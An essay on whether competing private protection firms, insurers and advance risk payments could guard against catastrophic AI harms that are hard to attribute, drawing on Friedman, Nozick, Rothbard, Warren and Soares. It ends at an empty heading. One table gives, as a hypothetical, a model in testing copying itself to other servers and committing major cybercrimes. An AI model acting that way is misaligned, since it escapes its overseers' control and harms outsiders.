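# Private protection against catastrophic AI harms that are hard to attribute

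## What private protection is and why catastrophic AI harm tests it

Private protection is defence against harm, or redress for it, that a company sells to customers. Much of it is ordinary, such as locks, burglar alarms, guards and insurance. A small group of economists and political philosophers goes further and argues that competing companies could do everything that police and courts now do, from catching thieves to writing the laws used to try them. Their standard examples are robbery, murder and quarrels between neighbours. Advanced AI systems pose a different sort of danger. A developer, meaning a company that builds and releases such systems, might cause a harm that ruins or kills very large numbers of people, that nobody can trace to a particular system, and that costs far more than the company owns. Whether competing protection firms could guard people against such a harm depends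 on how those firms earn their money and settle their disputes.

### Two firms and a stolen television

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, the economist David Friedman (1989) imagines a society with no government police. Protection firms sell their services to subscribers, and some also insure customers against crimes they fail to prevent. One customer finds his television missing and calls his firm, Tannahelp. An agent checks the automatic camera that Tannahelp had installed in the living room and finds a picture of a man named Joe Bock carrying the television out. The agent asks Joe to return it and pay ten dollars for the trouble of finding him. When Joe refuses, the agent says that six large employees will come for the television in the morning. Joe replies that he has a protection firm too, Dawn Defense, and that its contract surely obliges it to defend him against a break-in.

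This looks like the start of a small war, and Friedman notes that the novelist Ayn Rand rejected competing protection firms for that reason. He answers that fighting is expensive. If Tannahelp sends six men and Dawn sends eight, someone may get hurt, and both firms may then have to pay higher wages for dangerous work. If they raise their rates to cover those wages, a newer rival will undercut them and take their customers. So the firms go to an arbitrator. If the arbitrator clears Joe, Tannahelp pays him and Dawn an indemnity. If the arbitrator finds him guilty, Dawn lets Tannahelp collect the set, because Dawn never promised to help Joe keep other people's property.

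Friedman calls this a makeshift. Established firms would anticipate such clashes, and each pair would name an arbitrator by contract before any dispute arose. The timing matters because a murderer choosing a court after the murder would want a lenient one, but almost everyone choosing a protection firm beforehand, future criminals included, wants laws that keep him safe.

Firms then bargain over the law itself on their customers' behalf. Friedman illustrates this with capital punishment. Suppose that a court with the death penalty is worth $20,000 a year to one firm's customers, and a court without it is worth $40,000 a year to another's. The second firm pays the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without it, then raises its own rates by $35,000 in total. The first firm cuts its rates by $25,000. Each firm and each group of customers ends up $5,000 better off, and the firms use the court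 whose supporters value it more. Firms would have to settle how much care an AI developer owes to strangers through the same kind of bargain.

Friedman argues that honest firms can outspend a firm that sells its services to thieves. Stolen goods are worth less to the thief than to the owner, so victims will pay more to be safe than thieves will pay to steal. This argument assumes that victims do pay for protection.

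The economist Murray Rothbard proposed a somewhat different scheme, which Bryan Caplan reviewed at EconLog (2009). Accuser and accused may each go to their own court. If the courts disagree, an appeals judge hears the case, and any verdict that two courts share is binding. Caplan concluded that Rothbard had described a plausible Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing its conduct alone, because a firm that stopped settling disputes peacefully would face soaring costs and lose customers. He added that there have been many other equilibria in history, most of them worse, and that it is extremely hard to explain how a society would get from one of those to Rothbard's.

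Some evidence suggests that private justice can work. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, collected historical cases, of which medieval Iceland is the best known. Icelandic courts gave judgments but had no officers to enforce them. A plaintiff who won held a claim to restitution, which he could enforce himself or sell to someone stronger. The system lasted more than 300 years, and Friedman estimates that the rate of killings in its most violent years was about the same as the modern American murder rate. In Somalia after 1991, each person was born into a group that paid the victim when a member who had done wrong could not or would not pay. Powell and Stringham are sympathetic to these systems but concede that no modern, wealthy stateless society exists. Their cases concern killings, thefts, straying cattle and disputes over whales, which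 neighbours can usually trace to a particular person.

### In place of the state, or under its law

Private protection can mean two different arrangements. In Friedman's, firms replace the state. He defines a government as an "agency of legitimized coercion", meaning that people let a tax collector take their money but would call it robbery if anyone else did the same. His protection firms have no rights that an individual lacks. In the other arrangement, a state decides who owes damages to whom and enforces the judgments, while private companies insure, inspect and set prices under that law.

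Arbitration has existed both with and without government enforcement. Today a government court will usually enforce an arbitrator's award. Before courts did this, Friedman writes, the loser complied to protect his reputation, because nobody signs an arbitration clause with a firm that ignores verdicts it dislikes.

Proposals for AI can be further from Friedman's position than they sound. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) gives private insurers a large part in controlling AI risk, but it also calls for strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss, meant to deter) for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. A legislature or court has to impose each of these measures. If insurers restrain developers effectively under such rules, that is not evidence that they could do so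 without the rules.

Four camps disagree about how much of this work private firms can do:

- Market anarchists, Rothbard on grounds of rights and Friedman on grounds of efficiency, would have firms take over the whole of it.
- Minimal-state libertarians follow the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that one dominant protection firm would grow into a state confined to protection, and could rightly forbid risky rivals so long as it compensated them.
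- Advocates of private governance under law keep legislatures and courts, and hand much of the daily supervision of risk to insurers and other private bodies.
- Sceptics such as the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who modelled anarchy in the 1970s as a situation in which cheating pays each person whatever the others do, expect cooperation to fail without an outside enforcer.

### Some economics and some law

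Friedman defines an *externality* as an effect of one person's actions on others whom he cannot charge for the benefit or need not compensate for the harm. For example, a man burns leaves on his lawn, and the smoke makes his neighbours' eyes water. He may keep burning them even when the smoke does more damage than hauling the leaves away would cost, because he does not have to pay for the damage.

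A *public good* is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they pay, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for it, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light. "Public" describes the benefit, not the supplier, so a private company could put up the streetlight. The difficulty is getting people to pay. National defence is the textbook case, and Friedman himself titles his chapter on it "The Hard Problem".

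*Free-riding* means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if one pays alone, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so they get no station, although together they value it at 200. The problem is worse in larger groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces this point to David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a shared meadow but that a thousand never would.

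The law has two standards for when someone must pay for harm they have caused. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they failed to take proper care, as with a driver in a car accident. Under *strict liability*, they pay however careful they were, as with the owner of a pet tiger. In *Foom Liability*, a proposal about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves beyond their owners' control, the economist Robin Hanson explains why the law has both. Courts know roughly what careful driving looks like, but they are much less able to judge whether someone has used dynamite carefully, so they make the user pay regardless of care. He puts runaway AI in the same category as dynamite.

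*Moral hazard* is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A driver with full insurance may worry less about denting the car, so insurers monitor their customers. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers that use telematics, devices that report how a policyholder drives.

*Attribution* means establishing which system and which party caused a harm, well enough to hold that party responsible. In Friedman's story, one picture from the camera is enough. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that the wrongdoer was careless, but still has to show who caused the harm.

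### What the television had that a catastrophe may lack

The theft suits private protection because the victim is known, the thief can be traced and the loss can be repaid. The owner learns of his loss at once and has good reason to hire someone to recover the set. Tannahelp knows from the photograph whom to approach. Joe can fully compensate the owner by returning the television or paying its price, so both firms can treat the arbitrator's verdict as final.

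In many cases of AI harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, the victim and the manufacturer are easy to identify, and the manufacturer can probably pay for the damage. The Institute for Law & AI would even consider easing the rules for future autonomous vehicles if they prove safer. Private protection has more trouble with the largest harms.

Before a catastrophe, everyone is exposed but nobody in particular has been hurt, so each person's stake in preventing it may be a few dollars a year. Rothbard justified his two-court rule by saying that any dispute has only two parties, a plaintiff and a defendant. A reader commenting on the review at EconLog reasonably asked about a dam that fails and floods many farms and houses. Friedman guesses that the number of protection firms would be nearer 10,000 than three, and he needs there to be many because a handful could conspire to rule.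 If he is right, a harm to millions of people would involve thousands of firms.

Friedman observes that a citizen who works out which presidential candidate is best shares the benefit with 200 million people, so 99.9999995 percent of it goes to others. For the same reason, airline passengers who each lose a hundred dollars or so a year to inflated fares do not organise against the regulators, while airlines with millions at stake watch them closely. Friedman intends this as an argument against government, and it is a good one, but the same problem applies to private protection. A protection firm that wanted to restrain an AI developer would be working for a huge and scattered public against a single company with a great deal of money at stake, and abolishing the vote would not make that public easier to organise.

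It may also be impossible to identify who caused the harm. A catastrophe might involve several developers' systems acting on one another, a person who misused one of them, or the destruction of the records that would have settled the matter. Tannahelp would then have nobody to accuse, and two firms can take a dispute to arbitration only after one of them has accused somebody.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the maker of an AI system that killed a million people would owe damages beyond both its own wealth and any plausible insurance policy. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, further harm costs it nothing, so the prospect of paying damages gives it no reason to prevent that harm. A bad enough catastrophe may also leave no customers to compensate and no firm to bring suit on their behalf.

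### An invented developer

An invented example with round figures helps to keep these difficulties apart. A developer worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $2 trillion of harm, spread evenly over 200 million people. A precaution that costs $500 million a year would halve that chance.

The expected loss is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability: $2 trillion × 1/1,000 = $2 billion a year, or $10 for each of 200 million people. The precaution lowers the chance to 1 in 2,000 and the expected loss to $1 billion a year, or $5 a person. The precaution is therefore worth $1 billion a year to the people at risk.

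| Per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected loss | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss per person | $10 | $5 |
| Cost of the precaution | none | $500 million |
| Expected loss plus cost | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |

The precaution is worth taking because it saves twice its $500 million cost. But the developer pays that cost, while most of the saving goes to strangers. Unless something makes the developer answer for the harm, the $2 billion is an externality, like the smoke from the leaves.

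This case is mild in some ways. Each person would lose $10,000 in the catastrophe, which is painful but survivable, and using the expected loss treats a small chance of disaster as no worse than a certain small bill. Other assumptions give much larger sums. A commenter on Nate Soares's *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* started from a forecast of a 0.38 percent risk of AI apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at twenty times its yearly output, and spread the resulting charge over 77 years. AI companies combined would owe about $100 billion a year, not counting the value of any human life.

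Friedman's account of bargaining implies that the market should provide the precaution in the hypothetical case. A rule requiring it is worth $1 billion a year to the customers and costs the developer $500 million. Even if the customers' firms had to buy the developer's consent, any payment between those two sums would leave both sides better off, as in the trade over capital punishment. But the $1 billion is spread across 200 million customers at $5 each, and a customer who keeps his $5 is exactly as safe as one who pays.

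The firms would also have to reach this bargain, or impose it, before any harm had occurred. Tannahelp was responding to the theft of a television. But in 999 years out of 1,000 the developer has harmed no one, so a protection firm that demands a $500 million precaution has to justify its right to do so.

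## When a risk may be stopped or charged for before harm is done

In Friedman's example, the protection firm Tannahelp could wait to act until the television had been stolen. A firm protecting people against an AI catastrophe has to act beforehand, either by stopping the developer or by charging it for the risk, because afterwards there may be nobody left to protect or bill. Friedman's firms have only the rights that an individual has, so the firm's case depends on whether an individual may stop his neighbour from imposing a risk, or charge him for it, when it will probably harm nobody.

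### Nozick on paying afterwards

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) has a long chapter on this problem. It begins with a man who belongs to no protection firm and punishes anyone he believes has wronged him, so he may punish the wrong person. A firm could let him punish its client, check the facts later and make him pay for any mistake, but by then the client might be dead. Nozick thinks the firm may stop the man while it investigates if the probability of wrongful punishment is high enough, even if it is short of certainty.

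Nozick then pictures a boundary around each person, set by that person's rights, which others cross when they hit him or take his car. A society could forbid such crossings, which for Nozick means adding a penalty to whatever the victim is owed. Or it could permit them as long as the crosser fully compensates the victim, so that the victim is no worse off than if nothing had happened. Nozick asks the broader question of why a society should not permit every crossing on those terms.

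One trouble is that people get away with it. Let *p* be the chance of catching the crosser and *G* what he gains if he escapes. If he is caught, he pays compensation (*C*), suffers the distress and disgrace of a trial (*D*), and covers the cost of catching and trying him (*E*). Nozick says that the prospects for deterrence look dim when

*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Suppose a crosser gains $100 if he escapes and loses $500 if he is caught, and the probability of being caught, *p*, is one in ten. His expected gain is $90 and his expected cost is $50, so he goes ahead. When nobody can trace a harm, *p* is close to zero, so requiring even enormous compensation deters very little.

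Allowing someone to impose a risk or harm and compensate the victim afterwards also lets them pay too little. Suppose a factory owner would pay up to $1,000 to dump waste on a field, and the farmer would accept anything above $100. They would normally settle on a price in between. If the owner may dump first and compensate later, he pays $100 and keeps the remaining $900 of benefit. Nozick sees no reason why one side should always get the whole gain from an exchange.

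Nozick also argues that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people dread even when they expect full compensation. A man might think someone lucky to have slipped, broken an arm and collected $2,000 in court, yet spend an anxious month if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm, and if I do I will pay you $2,000." If society allowed such attacks, an attacker could pay his victim extra for the fear, but people who worried and escaped injury would get nothing, because they couldn't say which attacker had caused their worry.

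Fear is an awkward basis for a protection firm to act on, though. Nozick himself notes that a low probability may dispel fear, and few people fear a danger that few have heard of, however large it is. A firm worried about AI would do better to rely on two points he makes more briefly. Some injuries, such as death, cannot be compensated, and the person who causes an injury may owe more than he has.

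### Why Nozick does not ban every risk

If a society forbade every crossing to which the victim had not agreed, people would live in fear of being punished for accidents. They would also lose the benefit of many useful activities, because it is often impossible to get consent in advance. Someone may know that his project will hurt a person without knowing which person, and finding out might take a survey of the whole population. Nozick sees a case for allowing an act that does not cause fear if negotiating beforehand would cost more than compensating afterwards, although he doubts that efficiency alone justifies crossings that bring only marginal benefits.

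Under this argument, an AI developer's inability to negotiate with 200 million people is a reason to let it proceed and pay later, but the fact that it may kill them is a reason to stop it. Nozick admits that his considerations "do not yet triangulate a solution in all its detail."

Nozick has more trouble with small risks that add up. Each action might be so unlikely to hurt anyone that people wouldn't worry about it, even though all the actions together are alarming. Banning every one would be needlessly strict. Choosing which to allow, or taxing each of them, would require a central body, which a society without a state lacks. Nozick accepts that some market-like process might produce the right total amount of risk, but says that nobody has described one. This is a serious gap for private protection if several developers each add a little to a common danger.

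Nozick also considers a cut-off, where an action violates someone's rights once the expected harm passes a certain level. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny is a violation, which suggests a cut-off of one penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone already has an expected cost of one cent, so this cut-off would make much of ordinary life illegal. Nozick found no principled way to set it anywhere else. Most people accept mining and railways but reject compulsory Russian roulette, even if the gun has enough empty chambers to make the game no more dangerous, because they think mines and railways are worth having. That is a judgment about benefits, which a theory of rights was supposed to make unnecessary.

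For any given risky action, he says, a society without a state has these choices:

- Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if nobody gets hurt.
- Permit it if the person responsible compensates those he actually harms.
- Permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk, whether or not they come to harm.

People paid to bear a risk can pool the money and use it to compensate those who are harmed. This works for car crashes, because few members of the pool are harmed in any one year, but not for a catastrophe that kills everyone in the pool at once.

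Nozick thinks that people who forbid a risky action owe compensation to the person they stop. In a review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* for *Reason*, the philosopher Eric Mack describes a man running a machine on his own land that probably will not explode but might destroy the neighbourhood. Nozick would let the neighbours stop him if they compensate him for the disadvantages of stopping. Nozick justifies the dominant firm's ban on risky rivals in the same way. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he thought that outsiders who enforced their own rights put everyone around them at risk of open conflict.

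The invented developer's precaution would cost $500 million and is worth $1 billion to the 200 million people at risk. They could insist on it, reimburse the developer in full at $2.50 each, and still come out $500 million ahead. Nozick does give a protection firm the right it needs to act before any harm has occurred, though many people will find it strange that potential victims should pay to be safe.

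### Warren's critique

Nozick's critics think he gives such firms far too much power. The philosopher Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, points out that Nozick lets a firm forbid procedures it knows too little about, as well as those it knows to be dangerous. Firms would often know too little about AI development, because experts disagree widely about how dangerous it is, but they would also know too little about almost any new technology. Warren quotes Rothbard's 1977 complaint that "the sky is the limit" once people may use force against activities merely because they are risky.

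Warren would ask instead whether someone has begun an aggressive action. An armed robber trying to get into a house has begun one, so the owner may defend himself without waiting to learn whether the gun is loaded. Known robbers meeting for pizza have not, even though the meeting makes a robbery more likely. Warren rejects defining aggression by a level of probability because he thinks starting to cross a boundary differs in kind from making a crossing more likely.

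Warren's rule is much clearer than Nozick's, but it covers too little. Warren concedes in a footnote that it would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training a powerful AI system is more like the experiment than the robbery, since the developer threatens nobody and hopes nothing will go wrong. A protection firm following Warren's rule would therefore have trouble justifying any interference with the training.

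Catastrophes might be an exception. Warren imagines a Professor Evil who can destroy reality by pressing a button on his machine. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether this would justify overriding someone's rights, and Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question. Warren thinks it would be acceptable to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but his exception applies only to imminent catastrophes. It is hard to call a catastrophe imminent when a developer has a 999 in 1,000 chance of getting through the year safely.

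Warren also attacks Nozick's rule on compensation. If the two sides have not agreed on a price, someone else has to decide what is fair, and many libertarians deny that there is a fair price apart from what people actually agree to. Nozick seems to think that offering compensation is enough even if the person turns it down. Nozick's firm might also have to offer cheap protection to people who refuse to join, which Warren observes gives everyone a reason to hold out for the discount. Paying AI developers to accept restrictions could have a similar effect, since a company might start a dangerous project to collect money for dropping it.

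### Rothbard's demand for proof

Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, would almost never let protection firms act before harm is done. He would outlaw only physical invasions of someone's body or property, and he would allow force in self-defence only after the other person has committed an "overt act". Suppose Jones frowns at Smith from across the street, and Smith, who has an abnormal fear of being frowned at, sincerely believes that Jones is about to shoot and shoots him first. Under Rothbard's rule Smith is the aggressor, though he could have fired if Jones had pointed a gun at him.

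Rothbard considers the objection that this makes people wait too long. He replies that no rule can remove risk from life, and that letting people defend themselves earlier also makes it more likely that a frightened person will attack someone harmless. That is a fair point about Smith and Jones, who each stand to lose their lives. It is less convincing when stopping a harmless project costs a company some profits but waiting too long to stop a dangerous one kills millions. Rothbard would not accept that comparison, because he holds that risk is subjective and that nobody can measure one person's risk against another's. Without that premise, his reply is weak for catastrophes.

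Once harm has been done, Rothbard's rule is strict in one respect, since whoever caused the harm must pay even if they acted reasonably. In one of his examples, a storekeeper facing a riot in the 1890s shot a plainclothes policeman he had mistaken for a rioter. An appeals court thought the mistake reasonable, but Rothbard thinks the storekeeper should have paid anyway because he fired the shot. By the same reasoning, a developer whose system caused a disaster would have to pay however careful the developer had been.

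But the victim must first prove that the developer caused the harm. Rothbard requires the plaintiff to show a strict chain of causes from the defendant's act to the injury. Civil courts usually find for the plaintiff if the evidence is 51 percent in his favour, a standard Rothbard rejects as scarcely better than chance. If a court is unsure, he would rather it "let an aggressive act slip through" than use force against someone who may be innocent. According to the abstract of *Law, property rights, and air pollution*, the plaintiff must prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt, and there is no vicarious liability, so nobody pays for a wrong that someone else committed.

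Suppose either of two developers' systems could have caused a disaster, and the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that the first developer's did. Under Rothbard's rules, the victims recover nothing from either developer. The rules also would not have let anyone stop the developers beforehand, because neither had committed an overt act against anybody. A protection firm therefore could not legitimately use force either before or after a harm that nobody can trace.

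Air pollution raised the same problem. Rothbard held that everyone has an absolute right not to be polluted upon, but an article at Econlib argues that his conditions "completely vitiated" that position for practical purposes. His followers can still deal with some harms that have many causes. An article at Mises Wire gives the example of a Florida woman whose garden has flooded because of climate change, and argues that if the oil company Chevron caused 3.5 percent of the effect, it should pay 3.5 percent of the damage. This approach works if each company contributed a known share of the harm, but not if one AI system out of five caused all of it and nobody can tell which. Each company then has a one-in-five chance of being guilty, which is far too low under Rothbard's standard to make any of them pay.

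### Soares's apocalypse insurance

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares tried to give libertarians a reason to restrain AI developers that did not depend on catching them after they had done harm. He starts from ordinary liability insurance. Suppose 100 people each have a 1 percent chance of causing damage ten times what they can pay. On average one of them will have an accident, so the group can cover the damage if each person contributes a tenth of their wealth. Someone who takes such a risk uninsured keeps the profit if things go well and leaves others with the loss if they do not. Soares calls this "theft with extra steps" and thinks that whatever mechanism deals with thieves should deal with it too.

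Ordinary insurance does not work for human extinction, because an insurer would sell a developer a cheap policy knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants the developer to pay the people it endangers in advance. Airlines fly over people's houses with a tiny chance of crashing into them, and a strict libertarian might say that they should pay each resident a very small sum for this risk. Soares would have AI developers do the same, with a charge that rises with the danger. His proposal is the policy from Nozick's list that compensates everyone at risk, whether or not they come to harm.

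Advance payment works well for the hypothetical developer. It would owe the people at risk $10 each, or $2 billion a year. The precaution would halve that charge and leave the developer $500 million better off after paying for it, so the developer would take the precaution out of self-interest. Nobody would have to trace the harm, but someone would have to estimate the risk beforehand and find an affordable way to send $10 each to 200 million people.

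The charge for a risk to everyone's life, however, could equal most of the world's annual output. Suppose that a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing everyone, and that a life is worth $10 million. The annual charge is $10 million × 1/1,000 = $10,000 per person. For 8 billion people, that is $80 trillion a year, compared with world output of a little over $100 trillion.

| Value placed on a life | Charge per person per year | Total for 8 billion people | As a share of $100 trillion |
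|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 | $800 billion | 0.8% |
| $1 million | $1,000 | $8 trillion | 8% |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $80 trillion | 80% |

Even the lowest total is eight times what the hypothetical developer is worth. At $10 million a life, a developer that could spend $10 billion a year on these payments could afford to impose a yearly risk of about 1 in 8 million. The charge would effectively ban anything much more dangerous, because the developer couldn't afford to pay it.

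The right value for a life is unclear. World output is only about $12,500 a person each year, so most people could not pay $10,000 a year to remove the risk, and a value based on what they could pay would be low. But Soares asks what they would accept to bear the risk, and a poor person might reasonably demand much more than they could pay. Soares would base the premium on everything humanity might achieve in the future, which would make it vastly larger.

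### Can anyone set the price?

Readers of Soares's proposal doubted that anyone could work out the premium. One pointed out that probabilities depend on what a person already believes, and that there is no record of past apocalypses to calculate a rate from. Soares writes of a world in which 93 percent of the people working on the problem put the chance of AI destroying much of the future's value at 10 percent or more. One reader's charge of $100 billion a year was based on a 0.38 percent forecast of a somewhat different outcome. A premium based on 10 percent would be more than 25 times as high. Soares suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but nobody could collect on a correct bet on human extinction.

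A sympathetic reader worried that the scheme would punish people because someone thinks they will cause harm, and that whoever makes that judgment could abuse it to suppress activities a free society should allow. Another reader said that anyone who wants to restrict a person's liberty need only make up an externality. His examples included eating hamburgers, because of climate change, and gay sex, because God might smite the city. Others replied that people should pay for the climate damage, but that the claim about God is false. A court would have to decide which dangers are real, and many AI developers would no doubt argue that the danger from their systems is not real.

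Some people might refuse to accept a risk at any price. One commenter would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but said that with $50 million in the bank he would turn down any offer. Since a developer has to compensate everyone at once, a single rich person could block the developer. Fewer people would refuse a risk of 1 in 1,000, but among 8 billion some surely would. If the developer may go ahead anyway, someone has to decide what price those people should have accepted, and Warren and others question whether such a fair price exists.

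Developers might also offer to pay from the wealth they expect to create. The commenter who had worked out the $100 billion charge imagined OpenAI promising humanity 90 percent of the universe. The company could then cover the charge by promising 91 percent instead, since one percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion. It would be as dangerous as before. But if the rules forbade such payments, they might block a project with a 99 percent chance of creating a perfect world. Soares had anticipated part of this problem. He would let developers pay with a share of the value they capture, but he notes that the future is not theirs to give away, and that a more careful company might offer the same benefits a little later.

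He agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he had never meant it as a workable policy. He argued that imposing a risk one cannot pay for is "an indirect form of probabilistic theft", and that if everyone would die, the payments have to be made before the harm. This is a good answer to the charge that a libertarian cannot consistently object to what AI developers are doing. It is less useful to a protection firm, which has to set a specific amount and persuade an arbitrator that it is right.

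Another commenter tried to avoid the need for a price by starting from self-defence. If Bob piles dynamite against his neighbour's house and insists that it is only for show, the neighbour may act before Bob lights the fuse. The same might be true if Bob builds a home-made nuclear reactor with good intentions and poor judgment, so long as a reasonable person would expect it to cause serious harm. Rothbard rejects the reasonable-person standard as vague and subjective, but it would cover the dangerous experiments that Warren's rule leaves out. The commenter admitted that people agree much less about the dangers of AI than about those of reactors, and concluded that persuasion was the only real option for now.

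### Why Soares turns to states

Soares would prefer an arrangement without coercion, in which nobody would trade with developers that did not pay for their risks. He does not believe that the world can organise this, so he relies on the states that already exist. He advocates a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by an alliance of states, until people know how to build such systems safely, and he calls this a last resort. He had spent years on technical research because he did not expect governments to solve the problem. He turned to them when the research made too little progress, though he still does not expect the shutdown to work.

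One libertarian commenter thought this only moved the difficulty. If it is too hard for billions of people to organise and pay for protection through a market, it is also too hard for them to study the issue and elect a government that handles it well. This is Friedman's argument about choosing a president, and it gives a good reason to expect governments to do the job badly. Soares would still try because agreements between states have had some success in controlling nuclear weapons, and he names no private arrangement with similar success.

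## What customers pay for and what they leave to others

Even if a protection firm has the right to demand a precaution before any harm occurs, it still has to cover its costs. The hypothetical developer's precaution costs $500 million a year, and the firm must either pay the developer to take it or pay for investigators, arbitrators and guards to make the developer take it. Whether the money comes from people who buy AI services or from people who buy protection, the firm faces a free-rider problem.

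### What buyers of AI notice

Competition does make AI products safer in some respects. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, classifies accidents by who gets hurt. In a *product accident* the victim is a customer of the firm responsible, and in a *non-product accident* the victim is an outsider. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and who favours compulsory cover for catastrophes, also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. His examples from AI are roughly these:

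| | The victim is a customer | The victim is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A chatbot gives a user faulty advice | A model reproduces copyrighted material |
| Rare and very large | An AI coding agent puts a bug into a client's core platform, and systems shut down widely | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers who get faulty advice can go elsewhere. A developer that stopped its chatbot from presenting made-up claims as fact would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so Trout has no doubt that developers spend heavily on the problem without any law requiring it. Firms take less care when buyers cannot see how safe a product is. A good reputation can partly make up for that, but in the economic models he reviews, it helps less as competition increases.

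People who aren't customers can't put pressure on a developer by taking their business elsewhere. Many customers would also be victims of a catastrophe, but that gives them little reason to pay for precautions. Suppose the invented developer has 100 million customers, and a rival sells the same service with the precaution included for $5 a year more. If every customer switched, the public's expected loss would fall by $1 billion, so each switch is worth $10 to the public, twice what it costs. But that $10 is spread over 200 million people, so the customer's own share is five millionths of a cent. Some people would pay $5 to protect strangers, but a developer can't rely on them to stay in business.

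Markets handle some externalities much less well than others. A man burning leaves can settle with his neighbour. A factory whose smoke covers a city has too many neighbours to bargain with, though the city government can measure the smoke and limit it. If the smoke drifts abroad, no single government can deal with it. If the damage comes decades later, politicians who face an election next year have little reason to act, and if experts disagree about whether the smoke does any damage at all, even conscientious people may wait. Catastrophic risk from AI has all of these features, and investors expect the product that creates it to be enormously profitable. An engineer who resigns in protest will be replaced, and a company that slows down may lose its place to a rival.

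The head of an AI company is in a better position than the engineer because he can move money from making systems more capable to making them safer. If he thinks his product might kill him, he has a selfish reason to do so. But Trout notes that the leaders of these companies describe the race in existential terms. If a leader believes that the first company to build a very powerful system will decide humanity's future, he has a reason to hurry even if he is frightened.

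Trout argues that competition leads developers to neglect rare disasters. He cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question listed biased AI among its examples, about as many wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more", which he takes to mean that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The reports, all from 2025 or earlier, are better evidence than the survey, because a preference for more research does not show how much would be enough.

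### Friedman's dam

Although people who buy protection want safety for its own sake, they too may refuse to pay for the precaution. Friedman explains why in his chapter on national defence, using the example of a river that floods the land of many farmers. A dam would protect all of them or none, so each farmer has reason to free-ride, and if enough of them do, nobody builds the dam.

Governments solve the problem with taxes. Friedman objects that a government has no market test of what the dam is worth to the farmers, and that it often builds dams that return far less than the capital could earn elsewhere. He would rather have an entrepreneur estimate the dam's value to each farmer and circulate a contract that takes effect only if every farmer signs. Since a single refusal would stop the dam, a farmer who values it at more than his share of the cost has good reason to sign.

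The entrepreneur then has to guess correctly how much flood protection is worth to each farmer. A farmer who wants to grow rice may welcome the occasional flood, and it is fair to leave him off the contract. But once word gets around that rice growers pay nothing, Friedman imagines other farmers pretending to be interested in growing rice. The contract fails if the entrepreneur charges a real rice farmer, but he may not raise the money if he excuses everyone who claims to like rice.

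If the dam is valuable enough, the entrepreneur can bill only the farmers he is sure of and charge each one less than the dam is probably worth to that farmer. This is much harder with large groups. If the invented developer's 200 million potential victims were offered such a contract and only one in a million refused, 200 people would refuse. One of them might own shares in the developer. The entrepreneur could leave out the people he is unsure of, but the precaution is worth only twice its cost, so he would still need at least 100 million people to pay the full $5 it is worth to them. The whole gain from the precaution is $500 million, or $2.50 per person, and it would disappear if finding each person, explaining the risk and collecting the money cost that much.

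In Friedman's other method, an entrepreneur quietly buys most of the valley, builds the dam, and resells the land at a higher price because it is now protected. He captures most of the benefit, so a few farmers who refuse to sell don't stop the project. If the dam is worth more than twice its cost, he profits even if he owns only half the land. He must finish buying before the owners find out and raise their prices, and he can cut his costs by buying options to purchase the land at a fixed price.

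With AI, it is hard to see what an entrepreneur could buy, because much of what people would lose is their health or their lives, which they cannot sell. An investment fund with shares in nearly every large company is somewhat like the man who owns the valley, because it bears part of the damage that one of its companies does to the others. But it would still ignore losses to people who own no shares.

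Friedman's discussion of defence against foreign states involves a public of about 200 million people, the same as in the invented case. An anti-missile weapon fired a thousand miles from the target cannot distinguish warheads aimed at paying customers from the rest. One secret supporter of a foreign power could block a contract that requires everyone's agreement, and buying all the fixed property in the United States would cost about $100 billion in commissions alone. The main advantage of private defence is that it is worth far more than it costs. In figures from about 1970, a minimal defence cost $20 billion to $40 billion a year and was worth several hundred billion, roughly ten times as much. An AI precaution with the same ratio would be much easier to finance than one worth twice its cost.

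### Insurance premiums and the rival who skips the cost

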